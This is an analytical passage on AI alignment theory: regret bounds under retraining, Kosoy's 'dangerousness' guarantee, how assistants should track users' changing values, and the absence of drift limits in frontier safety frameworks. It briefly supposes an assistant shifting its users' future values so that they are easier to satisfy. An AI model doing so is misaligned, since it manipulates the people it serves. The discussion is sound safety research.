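A rejection rate of 15% doesn't measure how bad the worst answers are, because an answer that leads to a death counts the same as one that was too long. Christiano's argument for continual retraining explicitly assumes that no single decision matters much. Under that assumption, a system may behave badly for a while when its inputs change, but the total harm is small because retraining on new data corrects it.

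Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, express this as a formula. A *safety case* is the argument and evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. If r is the largest loss a single decision can cause, and k is the number of decisions before the system is retrained, then with a perfect training objective the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, is at most of order rk√T. For k = 100 and T = 1,000,000, that is 100,000r, or 0.1r per decision. Retraining twice as often halves the bound. But if one decision can do 10,000 times as much damage as the developer assumed, the bound is 10,000 times larger and may be useless.

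Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has proposed that a system that learns by asking its user questions should satisfy two guarantees. The first is a bound on regret, measured by the user's own beliefs and values. Because people change their minds, the bound treats the user at each moment as a separate player with separate beliefs, and it counts regret only for the players who come to exist.

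This bound fails if the user's beliefs are too complex for the system to model. The system might then be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe without knowing that it shouldn't. Kosoy therefore adds a second guarantee, which must hold whenever a few basic assumptions are true, even if the system has no accurate model of the user. These assumptions include that human beliefs don't change too fast, that a cautious baseline policy is fairly safe, and that most questions are fairly safe to ask.

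The second guarantee limits a quantity that Kosoy calls *dangerousness*. It compares two scenarios for any event the system could observe, such as the user ordering a shutdown. The system follows the baseline until the event in the first scenario and its learned policy in the second. After the event, both switch to the best policy according to the user's beliefs. Dangerousness is the expected value of the first scenario minus that of the second. If it is zero or less, the learned policy has left the user no worse off than the baseline would have. The switch makes it possible to detect policies that do no immediate harm but permanently destroy options that a better system could have used later.

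To stay within this limit, the system could predict the user's answers to a random sample of questions, check the predictions, and take only actions that the verified answers show to be safe, following the baseline otherwise. How long the check remains valid depends on the assumption about slow change. If the system predicts 1,000 answers correctly in a row, its error rate on such questions is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the user can change their mind on 0.1% of questions a week, that upper bound rises to 1.3% after ten weeks. Kosoy doesn't say how fast is too fast, so the number would have to come from a calculation like the one in the worked case.

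Kosoy also concedes that slow change is probably unrealistic, because people may answer the same questions differently when the order changes, but replies that if someone's beliefs are incoherent, any equally plausible interpretation of them should be good enough. That seems acceptable when choosing how long an answer should be, but less so for medical advice, where two plausible readings of what a patient wants could lead to very different harms. Users may also change their answers when they hear a counterargument, and no record of past answers can rule this out. Kosoy accepts that the guarantee may be unattainable if the system has to rely on debate to inform its user.

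Even so, it is right to limit dangerousness separately from regret. A regret bound can permit a disaster if it is rare enough, so an overseer needs a second requirement that good average performance cannot offset. But dangerousness compares the system only with its baseline, so a system can meet the requirement and still do harm if the baseline becomes harmful as conditions change.

### Which changes should the assistant follow?

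The speed of a change is a poor guide to whether it is good. An assistant could easily follow a slow decline in support for human rights without breaking the speed limit. If doctors discovered that a common drug was dangerous, users' wishes about medical advice might change within days, and the assistant should follow them immediately even though the change breaks the limit.

One position is that the assistant should follow people's current wishes. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change people in ways they can't foresee. An assistant that holds users to their old values could keep them from such experiences. But an assistant can match its user closely and still hold that person back. In a simplified version of the model with a single user, the steady gap between the user's values and the assistant's record of them is the speed of drift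 divided by the assistant's learning rate. With the paper's default settings, this gap is only 0.02, but the user lags 0.08 behind the changing environment, compared with 0.04 if the assistant had no influence. A developer who monitored only the first gap would miss this added lag.

Others would follow what people want after reflection. *Constructive Alignment* distinguishes momentary wants from practical goals, identity and lasting values, which can conflict with one another. *Moral Change or Noise* argues that AI systems should follow changes that come from reflection but ignore those caused by tiredness or lapses of attention. It also shows that the two kinds of change are hard to tell apart. The participants who came to rely on fewer facts may have been reflecting or merely tired. Their choices alone don't show which, so the paper recommends asking people for their reasons.

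Considered wishes take more work to measure, but they probably change more slowly. If the developer replaced the 2,000 quick ratings with 100 careful interviews a month and kept the other inputs the same, the speed limit would fall to 0.2 points a month, or 2.4 a year. That would still be fast enough for most of the social questions in the US panel data, on which roughly 1% of people or fewer changed their minds for good each year. But the best window is about 15 months of interviews, so the developer would be slow to notice a real change of mind.

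The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whom Tomašev and colleagues also cite, takes a position between the two, arguing that people whose values change should choose according to a weighted combination of their past, present and expected future values. This would dampen short-lived swings in values. Someone still has to choose the weights, and a system that can influence its users' future values could make those values easier to satisfy.

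A third group would hold the assistant to fixed principles, at least on some matters. Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting social change can be morally necessary. A fixed principle does not drift, so the assistant does not have to track it, although people may change how they interpret it. But a mistaken principle stays mistaken until somebody revises it.

These positions can be combined. Current wishes seem the right guide to style, such as the length of answers, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. Advice that could change someone's life should depend more on considered wishes. Rules against severe or irreversible harm should change only through an open decision by accountable people, not because ratings have drifted. The developer would need a separate speed limit for each kind of target, because the targets differ in noise, drift and margin.

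### Has anybody published a drift limit?

No safety framework or safety case from 2025 or 2026 appears to state how fast people's values or preferences may change before a developer should stop following them.

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, comes closest. It describes an AI system that does research inside an AI company. One of the sketch's four main claims is that the system's error rate, at most ε′ after training, will not drift past a slightly higher level ε during use. The worked case has the same structure, with 15% as ε′ and 20% as ε. The claim relies on continued training during use, with updates frequent enough to prevent large deviations. But the sketch gives no value for ε and no maximum speed of drift. It covers changes in the system's behaviour, not in what people want, and it excludes questions that involve value judgments. Buhl and colleagues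 also say that this part of the argument fails in high-stakes settings, where even a few errors can do great harm.

Company frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares these frameworks. METR later counted twelve of them. Their shared elements include schedules for testing models and conditions for halting development when dangerous capabilities appear before adequate protections. The testing schedules could include checks for preference drift, but that would be a new use for them.

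Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It applies to models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The threshold does not address how quickly a model should adapt to people whose beliefs and behaviour have changed.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes caps on influence but leaves their values as open research questions. The caps apply only to changes that the system causes.

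The frameworks' lack of a drift limit fits a wider weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave them a median score of 17% for risk analysis and evaluation. It also found that some commitments had apparently weakened without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily judge these changes when companies publish no record of them and the reasons for them. An overseer would need that record to measure how fast a company's rules were drifting.
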